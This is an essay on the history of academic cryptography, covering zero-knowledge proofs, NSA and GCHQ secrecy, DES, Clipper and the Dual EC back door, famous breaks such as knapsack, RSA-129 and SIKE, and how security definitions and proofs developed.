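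In an example with small numbers, a prover knows that 13 is a square root of 15 modulo 77. She wants to convince a verifier that 15 is a square without telling him the root.

1. She picks a random number, say 2, and sends its square, 4.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads he asks for a square root of 4, and on tails for a square root of 4 × 15 = 60.
3. She answers 2 on heads. On tails she answers 2 × 13 = 26, and he checks that 26² = 676 leaves 60 when divided by 77.

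If 15 were not a square, at least one of the two numbers would have no square root, so a cheating prover would get caught at least half the time in each round. After 20 rounds, her chance of escaping would be below one in a million.

The verifier learns nothing about the root, because he could have written the whole conversation without her. He can start from an answer, say 5, and divide its square by 15 modulo 77, which gives 53. He then records that she sent 53, that he asked for a root of 53 × 15, and that she answered 5. If he also makes up heads rounds, which need only a random number and its square, his forged record has exactly the same probability distribution as a real one. Goldwasser and Micali used this idea to define a proof as zero-knowledge if the verifier can simulate the conversation, given only that the statement is true.

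Goldwasser told Rosen that conferences rejected the zero-knowledge paper "like 6-7 times. God knows." Lipton (2016), in *Rejection*, also reports that STOC and FOCS rejected it repeatedly before STOC accepted it in 1985, but gives no number. Six rejections from those two conferences alone would mean the first submission was to STOC 1982, where Goldwasser and Micali presented the encryption paper. But Goldwasser says they did the zero-knowledge work at MIT, where she arrived later. Three or four rejections seem more likely, unless they also tried other conferences.

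Neither account gives the referees' reasons. Goldwasser recalls with a laugh that she and her coauthors' explanation at the time was that everybody else was an idiot. A proof that relies on conversation and coin tosses, and that can be wrong with a tiny probability, was an odd thing to call a proof, and Goldwasser says that some people objected to the word. Early versions of the paper also needed an unproven hardness assumption to show that the verifier could simulate the conversation. Some theorists discounted any result that relied on such an assumption, so later versions may have removed an obstacle by doing without it. Charles Rackoff of Toronto joined as a third author and strengthened the paper, but referees rejected it again.

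The community's small size may not explain the rejections. Lipton begins his post with a study of classic economics papers that journals had turned down, and economics is not a small field. But theorists had only two leading conferences, so a few sceptical referees could delay publication of an idea for years. Word of the work still spread before publication. Lipton's co-blogger Ken Regan remembers people talking excitedly about it at a conference in Sweden in August 1983, almost two years before STOC published it.

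Because referees did not accept their paper in 1983, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff shared the introduction of interactive proofs with László Babai, who presented a very similar kind at the same 1985 conference. In Babai's version, a wizard called Merlin convinces a coin-tossing King Arthur. Babai wanted to classify problems about groups and had no interest in secrecy. Goldwasser thinks she realised only at the conference how close the two ideas were. The journal version of her paper with Micali and Rackoff, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), took almost four more years.

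### Did it help to be small?

There is a good case that the community's small size helped cryptographers agree on definitions. In 1981, a student could catch up with current research by taking one course and reading five papers, and everyone who had taken the course started from the same examples. Researchers caught errors quickly, as when Lipton found the leak in mental poker and Rivest replied with a fix. Karp's question probably took a minute to ask, and the answer became one of the field's main definitions. Because so few groups were working on the subject, they were also less likely to invent and defend rival terms for the same thing.

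These advantages apply mainly to the first few years. CRYPTO's attendance grew about fivefold between 1981 and 2000, and agreement on definitions spread during the same period. Cryptographers defined authenticated encryption around 2000, when the conference was at its largest. If agreement had depended on everyone knowing everyone else, it should have become harder as newcomers arrived. I expect a small community to help most in getting a first definition accepted as the right kind of thing to have, and much less with later ones.

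The drawback was a narrow choice of topics. Goldwasser says that she and her colleagues felt no pressure to find practical uses for their work. An application was mostly a story that made a new idea easier to follow. Pseudorandom functions, for example, let anyone with a short secret key compute values that look random to everyone else. The researchers were interested in the function itself, and they illustrated it with the problem of telling friend from foe, in which a stranger has to answer a random challenge and only someone with the key can compute the right reply.

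Rogaway remembers the same taste at MIT, where people chose problems more for their philosophical interest and beauty than for their utility. He found these papers visionary, but he also describes what the group overlooked. Researchers who designed and analysed login protocols formed a separate community that hardly appeared at the main cryptography conferences. Goldwasser and Micali had defined secure encryption only for public keys, although most data is encrypted with keys that the sender and receiver share. Theorists took 15 years to adapt the definition to shared keys. Rogaway, who helped to do it in 1997, attributes the delay more to lack of interest than to technical difficulty.

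## Did government secrecy hold open cryptography back or bring it together?

Secrecy did some of both. Conflict with government agencies took time and grant money from open researchers and caused them a good deal of worry, but it also brought them public sympathy and taught them to distrust any cipher they couldn't inspect. It is harder to find a security definition that the conflict prevented or produced, at least before 2013.

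The main agency was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secrets on their 1976 paper, but it still regarded their technique as classified.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing work on cryptography could break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that he had acted on his own.

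Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, but they would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal. As Hellman remembers it, the lawyer added that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig speak at a symposium that October, because a long court case would be harder on them. They wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. Hellman gave their talks while they stood on stage with him, and the government took no action.

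Justice Department lawyers came to a similar view in May 1978, advising the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get permission to disclose cryptographic ideas, though a more careful review system might be lawful. The opinion remained unpublished until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Until then, researchers worried about a threat that the government's lawyers considered unlawful.

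### Secrecy orders and grants

The NSA had firmer legal powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed, and the order included no reasons, end date or route of appeal. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

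Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called this order a mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He had personally approved another order, on a voice scrambler. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed the scrambler for CB and marine radio. Inman's reviewers disagreed about it, and he preferred to err on the side of national security. That order lasted until October.

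NSA officials also took an interest in the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research at universities. In 1975 a grant holder told Fred Weingarten of the NSF that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten held up new cryptography grants for almost a week, until the NSF's lawyers told him they could find no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited him and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. He agreed to let the NSA review proposals but refused to accept advice to reject a proposal unless it came with a reason he could pass on. One of the visitors then wrote to thank the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of its grants, although it had not agreed to do so.

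Rivest's grant proposal was the most important one the NSA reviewed, but it described his plans in such general terms that the reviewers approved it. He later used the grant to develop RSA.

In August 1980 an NSF official told Adleman that the foundation would not fund parts of his new proposal because of an "interagency matter". Inman phoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman turned it down because he feared the agency would classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. Inman told *Science* that the proposals by Adleman and Rivest had simply looked like good ones to start an NSA grants programme with. But Wallerstein reports that the NSA had also told the NSF that publishing the results would probably seriously harm national security.

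The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay its publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest's grant. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other researchers for comment. After negotiations over the wording, Rivest got his grant in September 1981. He had mistakenly applied a year early, so the delay may not have hurt him much.

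### Voluntary review

Inman wanted Congress to give the government power over cryptographic research similar to its power over atomic secrets. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration was interested, so he tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The members had no security clearances and couldn't examine the evidence that open research was dangerous, so they agreed to assume provisionally that it was.

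They recommended that authors send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or delays, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could separate basic research from its applications, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It raised concerns about two, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. But the NSA was still concerned that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff had read it. The review system never became compulsory, and after about a decade it fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

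These figures suggest that review delayed very little, but they can't include papers that nobody wrote because the topic seemed risky. The Senate committee found no harassment of researchers but still thought the vague rules were bad for creative scholarship.

*Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Hellman recalls that once publication became a free-speech issue, the press sided with the researchers, and they learned that they could win the argument if they had it in public.

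### The NSA's reasons

The NSA had two main fears. Foreign governments might learn from published work that their ciphers were weak and adopt better ones, leaving the United States with less intelligence. Academics might also rediscover the principles behind American ciphers and help others attack them. Replacing those ciphers would be slow. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

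Inman told the House subcommittee in 1980 that the public researchers had not yet found anything new to the government. His staff worried about what those researchers might achieve in another ten years. He said he knew of published work that had already caused the country to lose vital information, but he couldn't describe the cases in an open hearing.

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was less than he had feared because people took up encryption much more slowly than he had expected. He said that encryption was available but there was no demand for it. Export figures from the time fit this account. American companies sold only $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices abroad in fiscal 1979, though the licence rules probably kept that number down. Inman now says he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make systems available to protect companies as well as the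 government. Hellman would still have done most of what he did, but he now thinks he was listening to his ego instead of working out what was right.

### How long should the DES key be?

Researchers had a more specific grievance about the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher for unclassified government data, chose a design from IBM, and asked the NSA to evaluate it. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

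The compromise gave DES 256 times fewer keys than a 64-bit cipher and 256 times more than a 48-bit one. At a workshop in August 1976, bureau officials estimated that trying every key on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. That machine would try every 48-bit key in under six minutes but would need 256 days to try every 64-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

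In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. The Senate committee had also found no tampering, but it reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Inman has since explained that the agency wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from anyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. In a security definition, this is an adversary model. Hellman and Diffie campaigned without success for a standard that would resist a stronger adversary. The two sides might have had a more useful argument if the NSA had stated its model openly.

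The NSA also asked IBM to keep part of the design reasoning secret. A second workshop in 1977 judged DES to be sound, but some participants complained that they couldn't assess it fully. Some of the secret reasoning turned out to be about resisting differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. Until then, DES was a widely used cipher with a public description, an unexplained design and a suspicious history, and many researchers studied it. They concluded that designers should explain their choices in public. This belief made people more receptive to proofs, but it didn't help them decide what to prove.

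### Exports and the Clipper chip

Export controls mostly affected products. US law treated encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s officials generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that these rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program that used a hash function to encrypt. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that computer source code is protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government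 relaxed the rules to allow exports of most commercial encryption, under pressure from software companies that were losing sales abroad. The courts never settled whether the licensing system was constitutional.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a telephone chip called Clipper that the NSA had designed with a secret cipher and an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key for every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Each conversation began with a block of data that investigators would need, and the receiving chip worked only if the block's 16-bit checksum was correct.

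The government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they found nothing wrong with it. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the block. Its 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try meaningless blocks until the chip accepted one, and then talk without leaving investigators anything they could use. Few people bought Clipper telephones. For open researchers, Blaze's finding was a good example of why a few trusted reviewers are not enough.

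### What GCHQ knew

GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had already invented public-key encryption by the time American academics were arguing with the NSA. Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ revealed this in December 1997, a few days after the death of James Ellis, who had the idea. Diffie accepted the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

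Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that everybody thought it obvious that secret communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. He argued in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (1970) that something similar was possible for digital messages, but his demonstration required impossibly large tables.

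*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) supplied a practical method. It is RSA with the message raised to the power N, the product of the two primes. With N = 7 × 11 = 77, the message 2 becomes 18, the remainder when 2⁷⁷ is divided by 77. The receiver, who knows the primes, finds that 18³ leaves 2 when divided by 11 and that 18⁵ leaves 2 when divided by 7, so the message is 2. Malcolm Williamson later described the key exchange now known as Diffie–Hellman.

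None of the papers these three wrote between 1970 and 1976 contains a security definition of the later kind, though they come close in places. Ellis called a machine random if nobody could work back from its output to its input by any method simpler than trying every possibility, but he declined to define "simple". He also noticed that an enemy who guesses a whole message can test the guess, and he advised padding routine messages with random material. The same attack is behind Goldwasser and Micali's test with "yes" and "no" twelve years later, but Ellis treated it as a matter of using the system correctly. Cocks also knew that an enemy could encrypt any message he liked. He used this to argue that sending many messages with the same N was safe, and his scheme had no randomness.

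Williamson (1974) came close to a reduction in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. He saw that anyone who could solve a certain mathematical problem could read the messages, but he couldn't show that anyone who could read the messages could solve the problem, which a proof of security requires. By August 1976 he doubted the whole theory because it had no proof, as he admits in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), though he noted that GCHQ's ordinary ciphers had no proofs either.

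Williamson also worried about how many keys the method could produce, and a definition of security would have helped him address this. If each side sends ten numbers, they can combine them in pairs to make 100 keys. He suspected a flaw in getting so much key from so few transmissions, but couldn't find it and asked his readers for help. Later cryptographers could use the hybrid argument, which shows that if no efficient eavesdropper can tell one of these keys from a random value, none can tell all 100 from random values either. Williamson mentioned openly published research on computational complexity and regretted lacking the background to understand it.

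Ellis defends secrecy by arguing that closed communities give cryptographers enough discussion to ensure quality while keeping their work from adversaries. Williamson's paper makes that harder to believe, since most of the people who could have helped him weren't allowed to read it. But the comparison with open research isn't entirely clear, because Diffie and Hellman had no definition of secure encryption in 1976 either, and GCHQ or the NSA may later have written definitions that are still secret.

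GCHQ's silence delayed the public discovery of RSA by less than four years. Inman's proposed law might have done more damage. The puzzles that led Goldwasser and Micali to their definition had little to do with the NSA, but under rules like those for atomic secrets, Blum might not have been free to teach his students from recent papers.

### A back door in a standard

Corrigan-Gibbs argues that after the disputes of the 1970s, NSA officials turned to research funding and national standards, where they had more control. In the best-known example, the NSA promoted Dual EC, a pseudorandom generator that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, then published in 2006.

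Dual EC keeps a secret internal number and uses two public constants, one to produce its output and the other to produce its next internal number. In a version with small numbers, every result is a remainder after division by 11, the constants are 2 and 8, and the internal number is 6. The output is 2⁶, which leaves 9, and the next internal number is 8⁶, which leaves 3. Whoever chose the constants may know that 8 = 2³. That person can cube the output to get the next internal number, since 9³ = 729 leaves 3, and then predict every later output. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to find such a relationship from the constants alone. It also drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has up to 65,536 possibilities to check.

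Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a short talk at CRYPTO in 2007. Other researchers had already shown that the output could be slightly distinguished from random bits, so the generator failed the ordinary definition. NIST kept it, and some companies used it. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had written the standard and built in a back door. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and withdrew it the following year. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew the relationship between the constants.

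The usual definition of a pseudorandom generator assumes that whoever sets the constants is honest, so a generator could meet the definition and still have a back door. In 2015 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues published a definition in which the adversary sets the constants and wins if it can predict output that looks random to everyone else.

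## Why did breaking schemes earn prestige?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, argued that only the key to a military cipher should need to be secret, so that the cipher remains safe even after the enemy has captured the equipment and the instructions. The enemy will eventually capture a soldier who knows the method. An army can change its keys overnight, but it can't easily replace a method that thousands of soldiers have learned.

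Kerckhoffs was advising designers, but his principle also lets outsiders attack ciphers. Anyone who has read a cipher's description can make up keys, produce ciphertexts and try to break them. The cipher inside the Clipper chip was secret, so only five invited experts could examine it. Designers of public-key schemes have less choice about publishing the method, since senders need both the method and the public key.

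Academic cryptographers therefore always had something to attack, and they came to respect a good attack as much as a good scheme. The first famous example was the attack on the knapsack cryptosystem.

### Merkle and Hellman's scheme

In the knapsack problem, you have a list of numbers and a total, and you must find which of the numbers add up to it. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But the problem is easy if each number is greater than the sum of all the numbers before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. If the total is 23, you can't use 30, and you must use 14, because 2, 3 and 7 add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so you need 7 and then 2.

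Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one. Suppose the receiver's easy list is 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30. She multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61. The results, 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22, are her public key. To encrypt the bits 10110, a sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers in the key and transmits the total, 147. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again takes the remainder after division by 61. She gets 23, finds that 2, 7 and 14 add up to it, and reads off 10110.

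An eavesdropper could try all 32 combinations of five numbers, but real keys had about a hundred numbers. The best general method that Odlyzko describes in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* takes about 2⁵⁰ steps for a list that long. The scheme could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, so people had a practical reason to want it to be secure.

### The $100 and $1,000 prizes

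Merkle was so confident in his knapsack scheme that in 1976 he offered $100 to anyone who could break it. Shamir kept one of Merkle's flyers. After years of trying, he found an attack on 20 April 1982, Gina Kolata reported in *Science* (copied to Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken*; dhp, 1982). Shamir mailed the flyer back to Merkle with a seven-page summary and received a cheque within a month.

The attack uses a pattern that the disguise leaves in the public numbers. In the example, 34 × 18 is 10 × 61 + 2. Because the remainder is small, 10/34 is close to 18/61, the ratio of two of the receiver's secret numbers. For the same reason, 15/51 and 17/58 are also close to 18/61, and all three fractions are within 0.002 of it. In a full-size key, fractions with the public numbers as denominators almost never fall this close together by chance. Shamir found such fractions efficiently with a method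 that Hendrik Lenstra had recently developed for problems in whole numbers.

An attacker doesn't need the receiver's own secrets, because any ratio close enough works. Suppose he tries 23/78. He multiplies the public numbers by 23, keeps the remainders after division by 78, and gets 2, 3, 8, 17 and 38, which is another easy list. The ciphertext 147 becomes 27, or 17 + 8 + 2, and the message is again 10110.

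Merkle had already suggested disguising the list several times, and others had their own variants. Gustavus Simmons first thought he could avoid the attack by choosing the multiplier more carefully. He soon began attacking knapsack schemes instead, and *A Preliminary Report on the Cryptanalysis of Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystems* (Brickell, Davis and Simmons, 1983) extended the attack to many more of them.

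In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) describes the cryptanalysis session he chaired at CRYPTO '82. Most of his planned speakers dropped out, and talks on breaking knapsack cryptosystems filled the gaps. Adleman spoke last. He had accepted a challenge on the first night of the conference and run his attack on an Apple II home computer. An assistant copied the computer's answer onto a transparency, and it matched the correct answer from a sealed envelope. Hellman then gave a concession speech.

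Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a knapsack with several layers of disguise. Ernie Brickell claimed the money in the summer of 1984, when he broke one with forty layers and a hundred numbers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

### Why a break is easy to reward

The audience at Santa Barbara could see in seconds that Adleman's answer was right, even if they hadn't followed his theory. An attack also doesn't need a rigorous proof to count as a break. Odlyzko (1984) published several attacks in *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* without rigorously proving that they always succeed, because it was enough that they worked when he tried them. One of them targeted a signature scheme designed by Shamir. By contrast, it may take years to find out whether the inventor of a new scheme deserves credit for it.

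Conferences rewarded breaking schemes. Between 1982 and 1984 CRYPTO published at least five papers on breaking knapsack schemes, and FOCS published another. The prize money was small even then. Dembart's *Secret math code cracked, posing a problem anew* (1982) quotes Adleman, whose own team had offered $100 for breaking RSA, on what such a prize meant to the winner: "It's not the money; it's like getting the ear of a bull." Merkle, who had co-designed the scheme Shamir broke, told the same newspaper that the attack was a great breakthrough. It probably helped that designers took defeat so well, since a designer who resents attacks can make life unpleasant for the next person who finds one.

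### A hard problem and an easy scheme

*Scientific American* reported that Shamir had found a fast way to solve the knapsack problem. Lenstra corrected this in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. Shamir had broken a scheme based on the problem but had not solved the problem in general. A fast general solution would have proved that P equals NP.

Merkle and Hellman had no reduction from the general problem to their scheme. An attacker had to solve only the lists that their method produced, all of which were easy lists in disguise. Gilles Brassard had already proved that if breaking such a scheme were as hard as solving the hardest knapsack problems, two classes of problem that most theorists believe to be different would be the same. This was a reason to expect that breaking the scheme would be easier. Shamir, however, had shown in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary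 Report)* that finding the trapdoor was as hard as solving knapsack problems in general, under certain assumptions. Presumably at least one of those assumptions was false.

The scheme also leaked information before anyone broke it. In the example, 51 and 55 are the only odd numbers in the public key, and the ciphertext 147 is odd, so exactly one of the second and fourth bits must be 1. Nobody found a way to exploit this, but Odlyzko writes that it made people suspicious. The leak is enough for an attacker to win Goldwasser and Micali's two-message game. But an attacker can also win that game against RSA as first described, which has outlasted the knapsack by more than forty years, so nobody could have used the definition to predict which of the two would be broken.

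### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977, the inventors of RSA offered a prize in *Scientific American* for decrypting a message by factoring a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Rivest recalls that they expected the factoring to take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland decrypted the message, "The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage", in April 1994, after about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had run their computers for eight months.

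Factoring the challenge number would have taken a machine that performs a million instructions a second 5,000 years, but anyone can check the result with one multiplication. RSA remained usable because users could choose longer keys. The challenge showed that the inventors' estimate was wrong and replaced it with a measurement of the work it took, which no security proof could have supplied.

### The attack that IBM kept to itself

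In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack on block ciphers such as DES. The attacker gets pairs of messages encrypted and studies the differences within each pair.

A simple cipher might add a secret digit to each message digit, replace the result with the last digit of its cube, and add a second secret digit, always dropping any tens. An attacker chooses the messages 3 and 5, which differ by 2, and gets the ciphertexts 6 and 8, which also differ by 2. Adding the same secret digit to two numbers doesn't change their difference, so the attacker knows that the two digits differed by 2 both before and after cubing. Of the ten digits that the first message could have become before cubing, only 4 and 9 give this result. (For example, the cubes of 4 and 6 are 64 and 216, which end in 4 and 6.) Since the first message was 3, the first secret digit is 1 or 6, so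 one pair of messages has reduced the possibilities for that digit from ten to two.

DES repeats a more complicated step of this kind 16 times, and differences rarely survive all 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion, to attack the full cipher, so DES resisted the method surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974, had designed DES to resist it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. So this type of attack had been known for some sixteen years before anyone published it. Biham and Shamir got the credit because they were the ones who published.

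### Two breaks in 2022

Cryptographers still break schemes that other experts take seriously. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the final round of NIST's competition for methods that resist quantum computers. In February 2022, Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed that a laptop could recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in 53 hours on average.

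On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key based on a 2011 idea called SIDH, to a further round. At the end of the month Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the processor as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, which was nearly ten years old. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. In under five minutes, the same program solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

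Other people could check all this immediately. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes a version of the attack that runs on free software, and a host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever broke the highest security level on her MacBook in 20 minutes.

SIKE failed for much the same reason as the knapsack. Each user had a secret map from one elliptic curve to another, and finding such a map from the two curves alone still appears hard. But to make the exchange work, users also had to publish where their maps sent certain points, and the attack relies on that information.

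### How an attack becomes a definition

The attacks on SIKE and the knapsack each showed that an assumption was false. People stopped using the schemes, but no definition changed. An attack leads to a new definition when a scheme does everything its designer promised and still fails its users, usually because a real attacker can do something the adversary model left out.

One such case came from Rabin's proof that anyone who can find square roots modulo n can also factor n. Diffie writes that he and Rivest each noticed that the proof also describes an attack. Suppose Alice signs numbers by finding their square roots modulo n. An attacker can square numbers of his own modulo n and ask her to sign the results. Her signatures give him the square roots that Rabin's proof requires, so within a few tries he can factor n and forge her signature on anything.

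Rabin's theorem was correct, but it didn't cover an attacker who can ask for signatures. Cryptographers began to suspect that any scheme with such a proof could be broken in the same way. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest gave the attacker this ability in their definition of a secure signature, and their 1984 paper, *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem*, presented a scheme that met that definition.

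Bellare and Rogaway did something similar for login protocols. Suppose Bob checks that a caller knows a shared secret key by sending a random number, such as 58, and asking for a tag that can't be computed without the key. An attacker who doesn't know the key opens a second conversation, pretends to be checking Bob, and sends him 58. Bob computes the tag, and the attacker sends it back to him in the first conversation. The protocol is fine if Bob has only one conversation at a time.

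Ray Bird and colleagues at IBM drew attention to such "interleaving" attacks but gave no definitions. In the definition that Bellare and Rogaway then wrote, the adversary controls every message and can hold as many conversations as it likes. Rogaway lists what it may ask for:

- Send delivers a message of the adversary's choice to one conversation and returns the reply.
- Reveal hands over the key that two parties agreed on in a conversation.
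- Corrupt hands over everything that one party knows.
- Test returns either the key from a conversation or a random one.

The adversary wins if it can tell which kind of key Test returned without having obtained the real key by a trivial route such as Reveal. The first three queries cover things attackers can do or careless users allow. The definition took years to catch on because theorists found the problem alien and practitioners felt the same about proofs.

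### What does it mean if nobody has broken a scheme?

Rogaway had come to this problem through Kerberos, a login service from MIT. He and Bellare read every paper on it they could find, and none defined what Kerberos was supposed to achieve. One of the papers, by Bill Bryant, was a play in four acts. A developer called Athena keeps proposing designs, and her colleague Euripides keeps finding faults, until he has no more complaints and the design is complete. Rogaway thought that cryptographers had learned to be ashamed of this way of working. He told Jeff Schiller, one of the people behind Kerberos, that Kerberos had no foundation and might be trivial to break even if it used a semantically secure cipher. Schiller apparently phoned Micali to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

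Rogaway's complaint is fair. Euripides knows only the attacks Bryant knew, and he has nothing to gain by finding another. But cryptographers can't give up failed attacks as evidence altogether, because they have no other reason to believe factoring is hard. How much they can learn from these failures depends on who attempted the attacks.

Attackers need the right skills as well as access to the full design, and a scheme can survive for a decade because the people who study it all know the same mathematics. Hellman told Kolata that he and his colleagues had looked at approaches like Shamir's but couldn't make them work, and that Shamir knew more about integer programming. The main tool Castryck and Decru used to break SIKE was a theorem by Ernst Kani from the 1990s, which specialists in a neighbouring field had long known.

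Attackers also need a reason to try and enough time. In February 1990 Merkle offered $1,000 for breaking Snefru, his new hash function. Less than 15 minutes later, John Kohl, a Kerberos developer, forwarded the offer to his colleagues and suggested using Snefru in Kerberos (*Ralph Merkle*, Kohl, 1990). At that point the prize showed only that Merkle was confident, as he had been about knapsacks. Biham and Shamir soon broke the fastest version of Snefru with differential cryptanalysis. After Shamir's earlier attack on the knapsack, Hellman had advised waiting at least a year before using any variant of it, but a year would have been too short for the variant that Brickell broke.

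Cryptanalysts are rewarded for breaking schemes, so one who spends a year on a scheme and finds nothing usually has nothing to publish. Outsiders then can't tell whether experts tried to break the scheme and failed or weren't interested enough to try. Cryptanalysts partly address this by publishing attacks on weakened versions. Biham and Shamir broke DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer before they could attack all sixteen, which gave users some idea of the safety margin. Such margins can also mislead users, as they could have with SIKE. Castryck and Decru, who broke it, list an earlier attack on SIDH that worked only for unbalanced parameters, which SIKE did not use.

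## How were security proofs checked, and how often did checking fail?

When Adleman's computer broke a knapsack message at Santa Barbara, everyone in the room could see that the answer was right. A security proof takes much longer to check, because somebody who knows the subject has to read it line by line. For most papers, only a few referees had a duty to do this.

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who have criticised provable security since 2004, say that proofs became central in the late 1990s. They write that anyone who proposed a new scheme without a proof could expect sharp criticism and rejection from the leading conferences. Referees wanted an exact description of the scheme, a security definition, a stated assumption and a reduction. Koblitz and Menezes think papers should also explain what the theorem guarantees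 to people who use the scheme.

The description, definition and assumption usually fit in the body of a paper. Authors tended to put the reduction in an appendix, which referees did not have to read.

### Changing one game into another

Long proofs became easier to check when authors wrote them as a series of small changes to a game, a method cryptographers call game hopping. It grew out of the hybrid argument, and two guides to it appeared on 30 November 2004. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) is a tutorial based on his lectures. Bellare and Rogaway's paper, published in 2006 as *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, developed a more formal method.

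The first game is the one in the security definition, where the adversary attacks the real scheme. In the last game, the adversary obviously can't do better than guess, for example because the ciphertext no longer depends on the message. The cryptographer proves a limit on how much each change from one game to the next can affect the adversary's chance of winning, then adds up the limits. If each of four changes moves that chance by at most 1 percentage point, the adversary's chance in the real game is at most 4 points better than guessing.

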